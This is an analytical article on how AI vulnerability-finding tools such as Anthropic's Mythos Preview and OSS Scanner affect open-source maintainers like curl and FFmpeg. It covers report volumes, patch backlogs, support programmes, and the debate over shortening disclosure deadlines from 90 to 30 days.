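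Anthropic's outside firms can cover more projects because they mostly check findings and write reports, rather than staying to improve the code. They also didn't build the model they are judging, so their verdicts carry more weight than Anthropic's own would, although Anthropic pays them. The May figures suggest that the firms are willing to disagree with the model's severity ratings. But a firm that works across many projects will know each one less well than its maintainers do. Anthropic also says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws.

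Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026), the page that explains the service to maintainers, describes the company's standard practice as sending reports "after they have undergone human review". Yet by November, 63% of the findings Anthropic had reported had gone out without an outside firm's check. In May, when it had sent 1,129 unvetted reports, Anthropic said it did so at maintainers' request. It now says on its dashboard that this "also" happens when maintainers ask, which implies that some of the 3,225 unvetted reports went to people who had not asked for them.

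Maintainers who enroll in OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched on 8 October 2026, at least choose to receive unreviewed reports. An enrolled project gets an initial scan, then periodic scans for new flaws and any that earlier scans missed. Maintainers can specify which inputs the scanner should treat as hostile and how it should rate severity, which should help with the two steps of triage that models do worst. They can also pause the reports or leave. Anthropic sets no mandatory deadline for publishing unvalidated findings.

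In *OSS Scanner*, an article on the German site KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) objects that the service moves triage from Anthropic to the maintainer. He argues that the service solves a problem for Anthropic, but that whether it helps maintainers depends on how much time they have. Anthropic partly concedes this. It accepts only established projects that matter to infrastructure and user security, and says the service is for those that can already keep up with verified reports of high and critical flaws. It also warns that the reports may overstate severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong.

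Unreviewed reports are a reasonable choice for a project with enough staff to check them. The maintainers know their threat model better than any outside firm does, and they hear about serious flaws sooner if they don't have to wait for an outside review. Arapov said that the reports OpenSSL received from Anthropic, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. A project run by one or two volunteers benefits more from fewer reports that someone has already checked. Sending unreviewed findings to maintainers who did not ask for them is the hardest practice to defend, because it leaves them to do checking they never agreed to do.

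### curl as a test

curl is a difficult target for any flaw-finding tool. Its developers have for years run fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed input to see what breaks, and several auditors have examined the code. By spring 2026, AI tools from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI had also searched it. Over eight to ten months their findings led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes, and probably a dozen or more CVE records.

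*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl with Mythos Preview. Stenberg had accepted an offer of access to the model through the Linux Foundation, but access was delayed for weeks, so someone who already had it ran the scan for him. The report he received on 6 May covered about 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

curl's security team spent several hours on the five and accepted one, with a severity of low. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour. The team classed the other as an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not present as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found these well explained, with hardly any false positives.

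Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found flaws at a notably more advanced level than earlier AI tools had. But he limited this judgement to curl and acknowledged that the earlier tools had an advantage because they were used first, when there were more easy bugs to find. He still considered AI tools significantly better at finding security flaws than traditional code analysers, partly because they can detect when code contradicts its own comments or the specification of a protocol.

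Later results make Stenberg's verdict on Anthropic look too harsh. The May scan had covered curl's HTTP/2 code and reported no memory-safety vulnerabilities anywhere. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find the HTTP/2 use-after-free, which Stenberg called one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. The project had published only two other flaws that it graded high since 2021. Either the May scan missed the use-after-free or the mistake entered the code afterwards. The finding shows that Anthropic's tools could find a serious flaw in code that many others had searched. It does not prove that Mythos Preview was better than its rivals in May, because OSS Scanner was a later system and may have used a different model.

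To fix it, the maintainers brought their next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would also fix 21 less serious vulnerabilities. The previous release had fixed nine. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in the previous few months, and reports of invented flaws had practically disappeared since the spring.

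Anthropic reported the September flaw before curl had enrolled in OSS Scanner. A curl maintainer applied to join at the end of October, and the email with the 45 reports followed on 5 November. The maintainers accepted five of the reports as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three others did not describe bugs, and the last was the one that had the problem backwards.

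The scanner therefore found a real flaw in 41 of 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the 45 were vulnerabilities. Stenberg judged the reports to be of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities.

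When Stenberg wrote about the batch, eleven of the bugs still needed fixing, and nobody had yet looked at 23 more findings that Anthropic had sent as ordinary bugs. Most of the problems were theoretical, and no user had ever run into them. He wrote that curl had joined willingly, but that it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

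## Reporting flaws at a pace maintainers can handle

Curl's maintainers still had much of the work ahead of them after reaching a first verdict on Anthropic's 45 reports. As Stenberg explains in *The pressure* (2026), for each confirmed vulnerability someone has to write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, write an advisory for users and discuss it all with the finder. Most finders look for flaws without being asked, and many set a deadline for publication.

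By late May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. He already worked 50-hour weeks, and his wife had told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. He said the maintainers could ignore the reports but felt obliged to fix software that runs on billions of devices.

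The Linux kernel has far more developers than curl, but its security team had the same problem. Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), said reports to the team had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day by spring 2026. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. In May, Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Tom's Hardware, many people were running the same AI tools on the same code and reporting the same bugs, because they could not see what others had already sent.

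Better reports do not necessarily mean less work. A maintainer can close a false report once someone disproves it, but a correct one also needs a fix, a release and often an advisory.

### Twenty-one reports and three patches a day

Anthropic's figures show roughly how far repair has fallen behind. Coopersmith recorded them on 22 May 2026, and Anthropic's dashboard gives the totals for 2 November, 164 days later.

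| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +21 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | +3 |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | +18 |

At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the 4,458 reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

The May and November counts are not fully comparable. The May count covered only Mythos Preview, while the November count covers all Claude models, so some of the increase may come from the wider scope. In November, Anthropic also removed duplicates that the May count may still include, which would make the growth look smaller than it was. Anthropic probably misses some patches too, because when a maintainer fixes a flaw without publishing an advisory, it relies on Claude to notice the change in the code.

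Maintainers have also had little time to fix the most recently reported flaws. If Anthropic sent reports at a steady rate, about 1,900 of the 5,087 were less than 90 days old on 2 November. But even if every known patch was for an older report, around 2,500 reports more than 90 days old would still have been unpatched. Recent reports therefore make up less than half of the backlog. The share of reports with a known patch doubled, however, from 6% to 12%.

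Maintainers had read many of the reports of flaws they had not fixed. They had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, so at least 3,006 had a reply but no known patch. Some of those replies presumably rejected the report or said the flaw was too minor to fix, and those reports will never lead to a patch.

In May, Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks on average to patch. That average presumably covers only flaws that had been fixed. At the time, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 flaws of that severity that Anthropic had reported, so the average is a poor guide to how long the other 455 would take.

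Companies that scan their own code fix flaws much faster than open-source projects do. Customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, or about 100 a day. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies repairing their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The customers had also chosen to look for flaws, and could presumably decide how many to look for at once. Models can help write patches in both cases, so the difference suggests that writing patches is not the main thing slowing open-source fixes.

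### Agreeing on a pace

An AI developer can reduce the load on maintainers by asking a project how many reports it can handle. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic promises not to send large numbers of reports to a single project without first trying to agree on a sustainable pace. Flaws that attackers are exploiting are exempt, since users are already in danger.

The promise leaves Anthropic a lot of discretion. The policy does not define a "large volume", and it only requires Anthropic to try to reach an agreement. The promise also applies to each project separately, so a volunteer who maintains five small libraries could receive five modest batches in the same week.

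A project that has agreed to join a programme can still receive reports too quickly. curl received OSS Scanner's 45 reports in a single email. Stenberg filed them on the project's public issue tracker over several days, and wrote that he did so to soften the impact on the team.

OpenAI makes no promise in its outbound policy about how quickly it will send reports, and one of the policy's principles is "High scale, low friction". However, a security engineer reviews each AI-found flaw before OpenAI reports it. OpenAI also sets no fixed deadline, so a maintainer with too many reports can leave some for later with less risk that OpenAI will publish the flaws before they are fixed.

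While a report is delayed, the flaw remains in the software, and someone else may find it. This matters most for severe flaws, which suggests delaying reports of minor ones first.

### Sending only the severe flaws

Anthropic gives priority to high- and critical-severity flaws, but in May only a third of the flaws it had reported were in those categories. Most of the others came from the 1,129 reports it had sent without an outside check, of which Mythos Preview rated only 175 as high or critical. Among the other 467 reports, about three-quarters were high or critical. Holding back the less severe unchecked reports would have reduced the total by 954, or 60%. But some of the maintainers who had asked for unchecked reports may have wanted the less severe ones too.

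Projects have a harder time doing this filtering themselves. According to Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* and related posts, curl's maintainers discussed dismissing all low-severity reports but decided against it because the CVE programme has an appeals process. If curl refuses to issue a CVE number for a real vulnerability, another body can issue one, and curl will have to deal with it anyway.

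Leaving out minor flaws would also leave some useful repairs undone, and attackers sometimes combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. Because models often overrate how serious flaws are, a filter based only on the model's rating would still let many minor ones through.

### How curl limited its own workload

curl's maintainers eventually took a break. Stenberg announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that the project would accept no vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August, except from customers with paid support contracts. Anyone else with an emergency would have to wait until August or buy a contract.

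The CVE programme objected that curl, which issues its own CVE numbers, had to respond to some critical vulnerabilities within 72 hours. Stenberg went ahead, reasoning that another body could issue a number in an emergency. *What the bliss taught us* (2026), his account of the month, reports that no emergency number was needed. The maintainers felt relieved within days and returned to neglected features and documentation. No company bought a support contract to keep reporting flaws, which Stenberg took as a sign that commercial users were not worried.

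One quiet month is weak evidence that pauses are safe, and Stenberg acknowledged that he could not yet know whether attackers had gained an advantage. The pause also only postponed reports. On 26 October, when the maintainers were again close to their limit, curl began handling low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg hoped that outsiders would help assess reports and check fixes, and accepted that attackers would have slightly longer to exploit these flaws.

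A pause like this can cause maintainers to miss fixed deadlines. Under the 30-day window that Anthropic will use from January 2027, the deadline for a severe flaw reported on 1 July would pass before curl's maintainers started reading reports again.

### FFmpeg's dispute with Google

The best-known argument about who should fix reported flaws began before Mythos Preview existed. It involved FFmpeg, a largely volunteer project whose code plays and converts video in browsers, phones and streaming services.

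In July 2025, Google's Project Zero began a trial of publicly naming the affected product about a week after reporting a flaw. The technical details would stay private, and the 90-day deadline would not change. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, said the aim was to shorten the delay between a fix in a shared component and its arrival in the products people use.

FFmpeg was soon receiving reports from Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding flaws. On 8 August, the FFmpeg developer Michael Niedermayer (2025) told colleagues in *fuzzer and security issues* that the project had 17 open security vulnerabilities from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated testing service, and that new issues seemed to be arriving faster. He said the "continuous stream of security issues" was one reason version 8.0 was late. Only some of those issues came from Big Sleep.

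More Big Sleep reports followed in August and September. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that Google rated most of the flaws low or medium severity, but the public entries put the volunteers under visible time pressure, and Google had not supplied patches. One flaw was in code for a video format used by the 1995 game *Rebel Assault II* and affected only the game's first 10 to 20 frames. According to It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*, FFmpeg called the finding "CVE slop" and asked whether trillion-dollar companies should search volunteers' code without providing fixes.

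Google's case was stronger than the game's age suggests, because FFmpeg can recognise a format from a file's contents. An attacker could therefore send a malicious video in the old format to someone who has never heard of the game. Google also argued that public deadlines speed up fixes and increase accountability. TechSpot's *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting* cites Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard, who defended publication as a public good even when it adds to maintainers' work.

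But the value of a report does not determine who should write the fix. Google had paid for skilled researchers and a lot of computing power, and regarded the findings as its contribution. FFmpeg's developers wanted Google to also help fix the flaws, especially since Google uses FFmpeg in its own products.

FFmpeg responded very differently in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found flaws in its code, including one that was 16 years old. The project publicly thanked Anthropic. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that FFmpeg explained that "there are real patches they sent" and added that many companies talk about supporting open source but rarely contribute code.

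### Providing patches and engineers

Torvalds made a similar request in May 2026. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes him advising people who find bugs with AI to read the documentation, write a patch and "add some real value on *top* of what the AI did".

When Anthropic includes a candidate patch, its policy is to offer to work with the maintainer on a finished version. OpenAI's general policy lists what its reports typically contain but does not mention patches, which OpenAI provides through Patch the Planet.

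Each selected project in Patch the Planet gets a Trail of Bits engineer for a week. The engineer first asks the maintainers where help would be most useful, then looks for flaws, checks them and submits fixes. Besides the 64 pull requests from the first week, Trail of Bits opened 51 public issues, and maintainers had already closed 19 of them with a fix. These totals leave out flaws the engineers reported privately.

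Even this programme finds flaws faster than its engineers can repair them. By November, Trail of Bits had written patches for 679 of the 2,055 issues it had reported. Maintainers had accepted most of those patches, and 207 were still open. The other 1,376 issues, two-thirds of the total, had no patch, so most of the backlog was waiting for someone to write a fix rather than for a maintainer to approve one. Maintainers could write these fixes themselves, but that would return the work to the people the programme is meant to help.

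curl took part in early June. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, wrote that the engineer's week produced a list of 22 issues, one of which curl was by then treating as a confirmed vulnerability. The list gave the maintainers "a little more to work on" at a time when they already had 18 vulnerabilities to announce in the next release.

Other participants were more enthusiastic in the comments that Trail of Bits published. One said that working with the engineers on patches "meant that important fixes got to our users very quickly". Another was glad to hand over triage and patch preparation to an experienced cryptography reviewer. A third praised the accuracy of the findings but said the project would need a while to get through them all.

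### Grants and free access to models

AI developers can also pay for maintainers' time. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026), which supports open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, GitHub and Amazon Web Services. Two of the foundation's security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money and plan to use it to help maintainers deal with AI-generated reports.

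The sum is small for the size of the problem. Split equally among the 680 projects that had received reports from Anthropic by November, it would pay for at most a few months of one engineer's time at each, or about $18,000. Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel said in the announcement that "grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem". He thought the Open Source Security Foundation could also offer practical help with triage.

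Stenberg would prefer regular income. He wants companies that use curl commercially to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers. Customers already pay for some maintainers to work full-time, but in May he did not expect many more companies to join them.

Free subscriptions cost AI developers less than engineers do, and reach more people. Anthropic offers up to 10,000 maintainers and contributors six months of its Claude Ultra plan under its *Claude for Open Source Terms and Conditions*. One way to qualify is to have packages with 200,000 downloads a month, but Anthropic makes the final decision and applicants cannot appeal. Recipients may have to pay for use above the plan's limits, and they agree that Anthropic may name them publicly. OpenAI offers core maintainers six months of ChatGPT Pro, which includes its coding tool Codex, and may also give them access to Codex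 Security. Willison's *Codex for Open Source* (2026) gives the price of ChatGPT Pro as $200 a month, so the six-month subscription is worth $1,200.

A model can reproduce a bug or draft a fix, so these offers may save a maintainer many hours. But the maintainer still has to review the model's work and take responsibility for the release. Six months is also short for a maintainer who expects reports to keep coming. Maintainers who come to rely on the tool may end up paying for it to handle flaws that the same company's models found.

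### The PHP Foundation's scans

The PHP Foundation, which supports the PHP programming language, used an Alpha-Omega grant, initially for six months, to hire a security engineer for the wider PHP ecosystem. In the first month, the engineer and a group of volunteers scanned more than 300 of the most downloaded PHP packages and nearly all the large frameworks. They shared hundreds of possible vulnerabilities, according to the PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering*, and maintainers published nearly 100 fixes. The foundation counted a correction applied to about 200 repositories as one fix.

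The engineer spoke to 35 maintainers and described only one negative encounter. The maintainers who contacted him offered to check the findings themselves, so he concentrated on writing reproducers, and the maintainers then handled disclosure on their own schedule. This probably helps explain the friendly response, as does the offer coming from an organisation within the PHP community.

Few maintainers wanted help with incoming reports. They told the engineer that report quality had improved greatly in recent months, and many used their own AI coding agents to check the reports. He was most useful on harder cases, including those where an ordinary model refused to help build an exploit, because he had access to models with fewer restrictions on security work. AI-written reports about the PHP language itself were less accurate and harder to understand because the language is complex, and he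 had not yet had time to help its developers much.

### More fixes to install

Each fix maintainers release also creates work for the people who run the software. Epoch AI, a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 large technology companies and open-source projects, including Microsoft, Apple, Cisco and Linux. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, these organisations had never published more than about 490 in a month. They published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

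AI has almost certainly made flaws easier to find, but Epoch notes that more people were also looking for them. The number of records also overstates how many updates a hospital, for example, must install, because no hospital uses every affected product and one Windows update can fix dozens of flaws. Still, the updates are getting larger. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises security teams to prepare for about ten times as many findings over roughly the next two years.

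Maintainers can make this easier by releasing fixes together. curl's October release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, and users had to install only one new version. But finished fixes must then wait for the release, and in an open-source project anyone can often read them in the public code in the meantime. curl accepts this risk for low- and medium-severity flaws, but it brought the October release forward because of a severe one.

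## Setting the deadline for making a flaw public

When maintainers receive more reports than they have time to handle, they often decide which flaws to fix first based on when the finders plan to publish them. Anthropic will shorten its publication deadline from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws that it reports from January 2027.

If the deadline is short, the finder may publish the details of the flaw before the maintainer has a fix or before users have installed it, and attackers can then read them. A long deadline leaves the flaw in the software for longer, and an attacker may find it independently and use it while users do not know they need to protect themselves. It also gives a slow vendor less reason to hurry.

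### Why finders set deadlines

For over a decade, Google's security researchers let vendors decide when to make flaws public (Project Zero, 2019). Vendors took more than six months to fix many of the flaws and never fixed others. After Google's Project Zero team adopted a 90-day deadline, one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and another vendor released security updates twice as often. Between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within a 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, with no patch available.

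*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) offers an explanation from economic theory. In its model, a planner who acts in the public interest, as CERT/CC is meant to, sets the deadline for making a flaw public, and the vendor decides when to release a patch. Working faster costs the vendor money, while users bear much of the harm from attacks, so the vendor typically releases its patch later than would be best for society. The planner can correct this by setting an earlier deadline, and sometimes the vendor then releases the patch on the day of the deadline.

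Arora and colleagues also let the vendor choose the quality of its patch, and found that more time did not always produce a better one. In another version of the model, some users could protect themselves without a patch, for instance by switching off the affected feature, so the planner could shorten the window further. But the total harm sometimes rose, because the users who could protect themselves made the others worse off.

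Some recent data fit the idea that vendors work to the deadline. The Zero Day Initiative gives them 120 days. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time to fix a flaw was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Project Zero gave vendors 90 days, and most finished within that time. The two programmes report different flaws, so the deadline may not be the only reason the fix times differ.

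The model's assumptions hold less well for AI developers and volunteer maintainers. Its planner wants what is best for everyone, whereas Anthropic sells tools that help people meet short deadlines. Its vendor can also work faster by spending more, as a large company can by moving engineers from other projects. A volunteer who already spends every evening on reports has little time to add. If a maintainer cannot work faster, a shorter deadline only lets attackers see the flaw sooner.

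A second model supports more openness. In *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a vendor's update protects the users who install it but reveals the flaw to a hacker, who can then attack everyone else. Disclosure can be the best policy only if the hacker could search for new flaws with little effort anyway. AI has made searching much easier, so more software now meets that condition.

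### Three sets of rules

Project Zero changed its disclosure deadlines three days before Anthropic changed its own. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, which took effect in 2021, a vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing the details. Zorz (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* that the team now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not a patch exists. Arghire (2026) reports in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* that the deadline will drop to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

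| | Anthropic, from January 2027 | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual window | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None; usually waits for consent | 90 days, then 60, then 30 |
| If the fix is late | May allow 14 more days if the maintainer is making progress and asks | No deadline to miss | Publishes on the same date |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, with up to 7 more | May publish without consent | 7 days |
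| If nobody replies | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes when the window closes | May publish without consent | Publishes when the window closes |
| After a patch | Usually waits 30 days before giving full technical details | No fixed wait | No separate wait |

Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 4 January 2027. If the maintainer does not reply, Anthropic will aim to contact a coordinator on 19 January. Under its old rules, it would have waited until 3 February. The disclosure window closes on 3 February, or on 17 February with an extension. If the maintainer releases a patch on 24 January, Anthropic would usually hold back the full details until 23 February.

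The deadline for a medium-severity flaw reported on the same day would be 18 February. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's view of severity, so a maintainer who successfully argues that a flaw is medium rather than high gains 15 days. OpenAI's written policy is less accommodating, and lists a "material difference in views around severity or patching" among the reasons it may publish.

OpenAI otherwise gives maintainers the most time. When it announced its open-ended timelines in June 2025, it called them "intentionally developer-friendly". It expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, that might need closer collaboration and more time to fix properly. Anthropic and Project Zero also expect many more bugs to be found, but have concluded that vendors need to move faster. The disadvantage of open-ended timelines is that maintainers cannot tell in advance when OpenAI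 will stop waiting and make a flaw public.

Project Zero's new rule is the easiest to predict. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, writes that the team now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and that negotiating with vendors over whether a bug was fixed or a grace period applied was becoming unmanageable. The new rule helps vendors that work quickly and hurts those that finish just in time. A vendor that patched on day 47 used to have until day 77 before the details were published and now has until day 90. A vendor that patched on day 83 used to get 30 days for users to update and now gets seven.

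### How likely is rediscovery?

Anthropic justifies its shorter windows mainly by arguing that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

P is the chance that someone else finds the flaw before the window closes, T is the length of the window in years, and λ is the rate of rediscovery. The formula assumes that rediscovery is equally likely every day. If the chance of rediscovery over a full year is p, then λ = −ln(1 − p).

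The usual starting point is a 2017 study by the research organisation RAND of just over 200 zero-day exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. CyberScoop quotes its finding that after a year, others had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile. This makes λ about 0.059 per year, so P is about 1.4% over ninety days (0.247 of a year).

| Chance of rediscovery in a year | Within 30 days | Within 45 days | Within 90 days |
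|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | 0.5% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 50% (illustrative) | 5.5% | 8.2% | 16% |
| 90% (illustrative) | 17% | 25% | 43% |

When a company reports thousands of flaws, other people are likely to find some of them even if the chance for each flaw is small. If all 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November stayed private and unfixed for 90 days, other people would find about 73 of them at RAND's rate of rediscovery and about 800 at a rate of 50% a year.

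RAND's data do not fit a constant rate very well. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* gives the measured risk in the first 90 days as under 1%, lower than the formula's 1.4%. Over the full 14 years, the measured figure was 40%, compared with the formula's 56%. The sample was small and possibly unusual. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, defines a collision as a flaw that others discovered and disclosed. This excludes flaws that attackers found and kept secret, so the true rate may have been higher.

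More important, the study predates AI models that can find flaws, and nobody appears to have published a comparable yearly rate since. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which models a race between bounty hunters and attackers, still uses RAND's figures and acknowledges that some of its other data end in 2020 and 2021.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly maintainers' experience. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a mailing-list discussion, that several independent groups using AI were reporting the same issues during the embargo. Lbath and colleagues note that three parties reported one PHP flaw within six weeks. In its documentation, the Linux kernel project now tells people to treat bugs they find with AI as public, because its security team keeps seeing several researchers report the same bug,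 often on the same day.

These examples show that rediscovery has become common in software that many people search for flaws, but a little-used library may not be searched again for years. Models also find some flaws more consistently than others. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran 300 scans of the same JavaScript code. The models consistently found the flaws on a reference list, but their other findings varied heavily between runs. Some of those other findings may have been false alarms. Still, a single rediscovery rate for all AI-found flaws would probably be too low for the obvious ones and too high for the rest.

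Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but its announcement gives no figure. Its dashboard doesn't provide one either, because it includes already-reported bugs among its true positives without showing how many there are. The duplicates in the OSS Scanner trial do not show how quickly anyone else found the same flaws.

To measure the rate, Anthropic could publish how many of the flaws it reports are also reported independently by someone else before the fix, and how many days after its own report. If it kept 1,000 flaws private for 90 days and others reported 157 of them, the rate would be about 50% a year. Anthropic should already know of some of these cases from maintainers' replies.

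### When a shorter window reduces the danger

A high rate of rediscovery would not by itself prove that a 30-day deadline is better than a 90-day one. Suppose a maintainer would fix a flaw on day 90 under the old deadline. Under the new one, either the maintainer fixes it by day 30 or Anthropic publishes it without a fix. If the rediscovery rate is 50% a year, the faster fix lowers the chance that an outsider learns of the flaw before it is fixed from 16% to 5.5%, but publishing without a fix raises that chance to 100%.

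On these numbers, the shorter window reduces the average chance only if at least about 89% of such maintainers meet the new deadline. The required share is 99% at RAND's rate, and it would still be more than two-thirds if the yearly rate were 90%.

This comparison is too harsh on the shorter window in one respect. It treats publication as being as bad as secret discovery by an attacker, but publication also warns users, who can sometimes switch off a feature or disconnect a machine. Attackers also ignore most published flaws. Joos (2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck found confirmed attacks using only 14 of 1,061 flaws traced to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. But many of those flaws presumably had patches, so the figure may understate the danger of publishing unpatched ones. The case for 30 days therefore depends heavily on how many maintainers can work faster.

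Some maintainers would go further and give up private handling altogether. Bachmeyer (2026), in the same discussion as Lang, argued that keeping an embargo takes work and can itself delay the patch, and that secrecy achieves little if another researcher with a similar model may already have found the flaw. He would refuse embargoes for AI-found flaws and fix them in public as quickly as possible. The company ROI AI replied that public reports put maintainers under more time pressure and help attackers, and that duplicate reports can at least show which flaws to fix first. Bachmeyer answered that a duplicate was a reason to drop the embargo. His argument is strongest for flaws that several people have already reported, but refusing embargoes for every AI-found flaw would also expose those that nobody else had noticed.

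### Pressure on volunteers

Volunteers are the least able to meet a shorter deadline. Anthropic concedes that its new windows may put more pressure on maintainers, but points to the help it already offers, such as suggested patches and free subscriptions, and to a programme that loosens Claude's safeguards for approved security work.

Those measures help with writing a fix, but maintainers have so far repaired few of the flaws. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 5% of those that Anthropic sent directly. Maintainers had fixed 94% of the reports from Google's Big Sleep (82 of 87). The researchers caution that the programmes' reports differ in age, severity, validity and target. Many of Anthropic's reports were also too recent for a fair comparison.

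Well-funded vendors can already meet a 30-day deadline. Google's Chrome team fixed flaws in a median of 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. The median in the latest Zero Day Initiative figures is much longer, at 148 days, but those figures cover only 28 fixes over six weeks. A single 30-day deadline gives the Chrome team and a lone volunteer the same amount of time, although only the volunteer is likely to need the extension.

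The new deadlines do not apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner. This may exempt many reports. Most of the reports Anthropic had sent by November had not gone through an outside firm, although its own staff may have reviewed some of them. The exemption means that volunteers do not face a deadline on a report that may be false. The deadlines therefore apply mainly to the reports most likely to be correct, which is sensible if those are the ones that put users at risk.

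### Industrial equipment and other slow updates

A factory or power station may have to wait for a planned shutdown before installing a patch, and its suppliers release updates less often. In a report on the cost of maintaining cyber weapons, RAND found that minor updates arrived every 20 days on average for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems.

Anthropic accepts that 30 or 45 days will not always be enough for critical infrastructure, or for flaws that require a change to an internet standard. In those cases it says it will agree a timeline with the vendor. It can also wait more than 30 days after a patch before publishing the details if the patch is unusually hard to install or the software is very widely used. *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began a separate programme that brings Claude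 to defenders of industrial systems, with 11 firms taking part.

The exception works best when Anthropic reports a flaw directly to an equipment maker, but the flaw is often in an open-source library inside the equipment. The library's maintainer may release a patch within a week without knowing which factories use the library, and Anthropic may not know either. The 30-day wait would then end long before a typical industrial update. Anthropic could ask equipment makers which libraries they depend on, but its policy does not require this.

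Ordinary computers can also be slow to get updates. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of 8.4 million vulnerable machines, while manual updates took 41. After 30 days, many users would still be exposed.

### Patches that reveal the flaw

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether to wait after a patch is released before publishing a flaw's details. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw almost immediately from the changed code. She considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume that attacks can begin as soon as the patch appears. Holding back the details would then do little except give users a false sense of secrecy. She wants vendors to deliver patches faster or protect users in other ways until the patches arrive.

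Demonstrations support her view. Lbath and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote browser exploits from public patches within hours. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, developed attacks against six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out.

Attackers' recorded behaviour has changed less. Lbath and colleagues studied flaws that entered CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws within 90 days of their CVE record, and found that the median delay had stayed between two and five days since 2022. Public exploit code appeared a median of five days after the record in 2026, slightly later than in earlier years. VulnCheck found a larger change, with the median time from disclosure to the first confirmed attack falling from 120 days to 80 in a year. Its figure includes slower attacks that the CISA comparison leaves out, so both findings may be correct.

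Anthropic replies that users need time to install a fix before detailed instructions for an attack become public. It will shorten the wait if the details are already public or if publishing them would help defenders stop an attack. This is a reasonable compromise if the wait stops attackers who lack the skill or tools to study a patch. The wait will become less useful as capable models spread, and it also hinders defenders, who use the same details to check whether a fix works and to detect attacks.

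### One company's deadline as everyone's norm

No public body has chosen either 90 or 30 days as the industry standard. In its announcement, Anthropic does not mention consulting maintainers about the numbers or directly answer the objection that a private company is setting a norm for everyone. It says the changes are meant to keep pace with AI and strike the right balance for defenders. Anthropic can also point out that Project Zero has independently announced a move to 30 days, although Project Zero has given vendors another year to prepare.

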